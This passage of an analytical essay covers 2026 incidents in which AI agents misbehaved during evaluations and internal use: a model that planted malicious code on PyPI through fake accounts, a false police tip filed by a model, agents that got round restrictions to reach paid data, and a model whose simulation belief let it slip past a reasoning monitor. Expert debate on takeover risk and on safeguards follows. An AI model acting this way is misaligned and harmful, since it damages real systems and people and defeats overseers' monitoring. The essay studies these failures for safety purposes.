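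Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around a restriction to reach paid data. Some of these cases involved American government websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

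This looks more like thoughtlessness than the pursuit of a goal. Haiku 4.5 had no use for the tip and gained nothing from deceiving the police. Filling in a form is an obvious example of a task on a web page, and the model did not account for the real people who would read the form.

### "Early warning shots"

Hassabis called the hacks "early warning shots" at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October. He said that systems "aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major", but that incidents could become major "next year and the next couple years" unless companies and governments did more to secure AI systems. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026) also reports that he wanted to borrow ideas from biology and the nuclear industry and wanted a certification process that could change quickly with the technology.

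His remarks applied to his own company too. Järviniemi and colleagues list Google among the companies with similar incidents, citing its September disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same conference that rogue AI had made 2026 a "sobering year". According to The News International, he wanted AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people slow them down or shut them off.

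His March forecast could mean that the systems of the time did not go rogue at all, or only that they were too weak to do major damage. The January intrusion rules out the first reading, but on the second he has been right so far. He has also moved his dates forward. In the March interview he gave 2028 to 2030, and in Dublin he gave 2027 and the year or so after it.

His explanation that the agents were too weak to do much damage is incomplete. Mythos 5 was strong enough to get malicious software onto 15 real systems. Human vigilance also mattered. In AISI's test, a maintainer read the code carefully, and the institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on it.

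A month before Dublin, Hassabis had helped launch the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. He is a director, along with Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their launch essay lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and adds "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". Placing loss of control in the future seems odd so soon after the summer's break-ins, unless the directors mean a system that people cannot stop. AISI quickly stopped its agents. Legg told the Financial Times that safety controls must keep up with capabilities and that Amodei's call for slower releases was "worth considering".

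### The alarmed and the sceptics

Some researchers are far more worried than Hassabis. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, warned that AI could "kill all humans" and that time to prevent it might be running out. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) describes growing public alarm, which Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had already contributed to.

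Geoffrey Hinton has made the best-known argument for this level of concern. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and that December he told the BBC there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. He reasons that gaining more control is a useful step towards almost any goal, so an agent could seek power even if nobody intended it to. He also points out that there are very few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, the best he can offer being a baby and its mother.

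Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, has long thought such fears premature. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He later argued that safety depends on how people use a technology, giving the example of an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In December 2023 he described giving GPT-4 a pretend command that would start a nuclear war, then asking it to cut carbon emissions and reminding it that people cause them. He tried many versions of the request, but GPT-4 never used the command and instead proposed things like a publicity campaign.

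The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because organisations take decades to adopt new technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think the danger comes from a system's power to change things in the world, and that people decide how much of that power it gets. An agent would have to prove reliable in small jobs before anyone gave it a critical one, and one that took its orders too literally would fail early. They recommend defences that work even if the model is badly misaligned, such as limiting its access, keeping audit records and installing automatic cut-offs.

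### Whether small failures predict large ones

Calling the incidents "warning shots" assumes that bigger ones will follow. AISI's results partly support this. If difficulty is all that stops a model from attacking, a more capable successor with the same tendencies will attack more often. Across three successive OpenAI models, the attack rate rose from 0% (GPT-5.5) to 7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 32% (GPT-6 Astra), although the last figure is uncertain because Astra believed its tools were fake.

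The false belief behind several attacks can also arise during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, though most of that traffic probably offered little opportunity for harm.

Sceptics can reply that the agents in the serious cases had been told to hack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It extended its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident as severe as its four. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case.

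The incidents are good evidence that more capable agents could do more damage while carrying out tasks people gave them. They are much weaker evidence for human extinction, which would require a system to keep going while large numbers of people tried to stop it. No agent in these cases resisted being shut down, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of a goal beyond the exercise. Hinton's argument gets some support from Mythos 5, which had no general interest in money but looked for some during its attack on PyPI because it needed a phone number to open an account for the exercise.

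### Whether safeguards are keeping up

Anthropic's newer models attack less often than Mythos 5, and biased reasoning has generally declined from one released model to the next. In an experiment, more safety training reduced it further. The company also found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5, a model for general release, would have blocked all three of its main incidents. This fits Ng's view that safety depends on the application, since the models did their damage in a configuration that ordinary customers could not buy.

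But the scores may have improved partly because the models got better at recognising tests. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that AISI might be testing its alignment, while Anthropic's later models raised this much more often. So the institute can't tell how much of the improvement is genuine. Anthropic gives more credit to changes in training, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) treats this as the main disagreement between the two investigations.

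Ng's experiment with GPT-4 has a similar weakness. He asked a short question and got a sensible answer. Mythos 5 also gave sensible answers when AISI asked whether an attack would hurt someone, but it carried on attacking after resuming its task. A brief conversation with a model may reveal little about how it will behave 20 hours into a difficult task.

Biased reasoning can also defeat monitoring. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance.

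Narayanan and Kapoor expect early tests to expose unreliable systems before anyone trusts them with important work. In this case early tests did not, and testers uncovered the problem only by accident, after the agents had reached real targets. Outside testing also depends on developers' cooperation. In September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A day later, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the company said it had signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate its incidents independently.

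### Whether people can contain the damage

Ordinary precautions worked surprisingly well in 2026. A maintainer read code before accepting it, a stranger opened a suspicious file in isolation, and a spam filter caught the false tip. None of these precautions depended on knowing whether an AI was responsible, what its goal was or whether it believed it was in a simulation. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this approach, and these cases are the best evidence for their side.

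Precautions have a worse record where they depended on somebody setting them up correctly. Anthropic and its testing partner meant to keep Claude off the internet but failed, in exercises involving four different models. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four intrusions, and it is probably right. But the exercises also show that a simple, well-understood safeguard can fail for months even when specialists in AI safety are responsible for it.

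People were often slow to notice, too. AISI's alarm came three days after its agents began misbehaving. The police did not hear about the false tip for two months, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion. These delays did little harm because the agents stopped when their tasks ended. A company that keeps agents running all year will not have that protection, so it will need to catch problems while the agents are still working.
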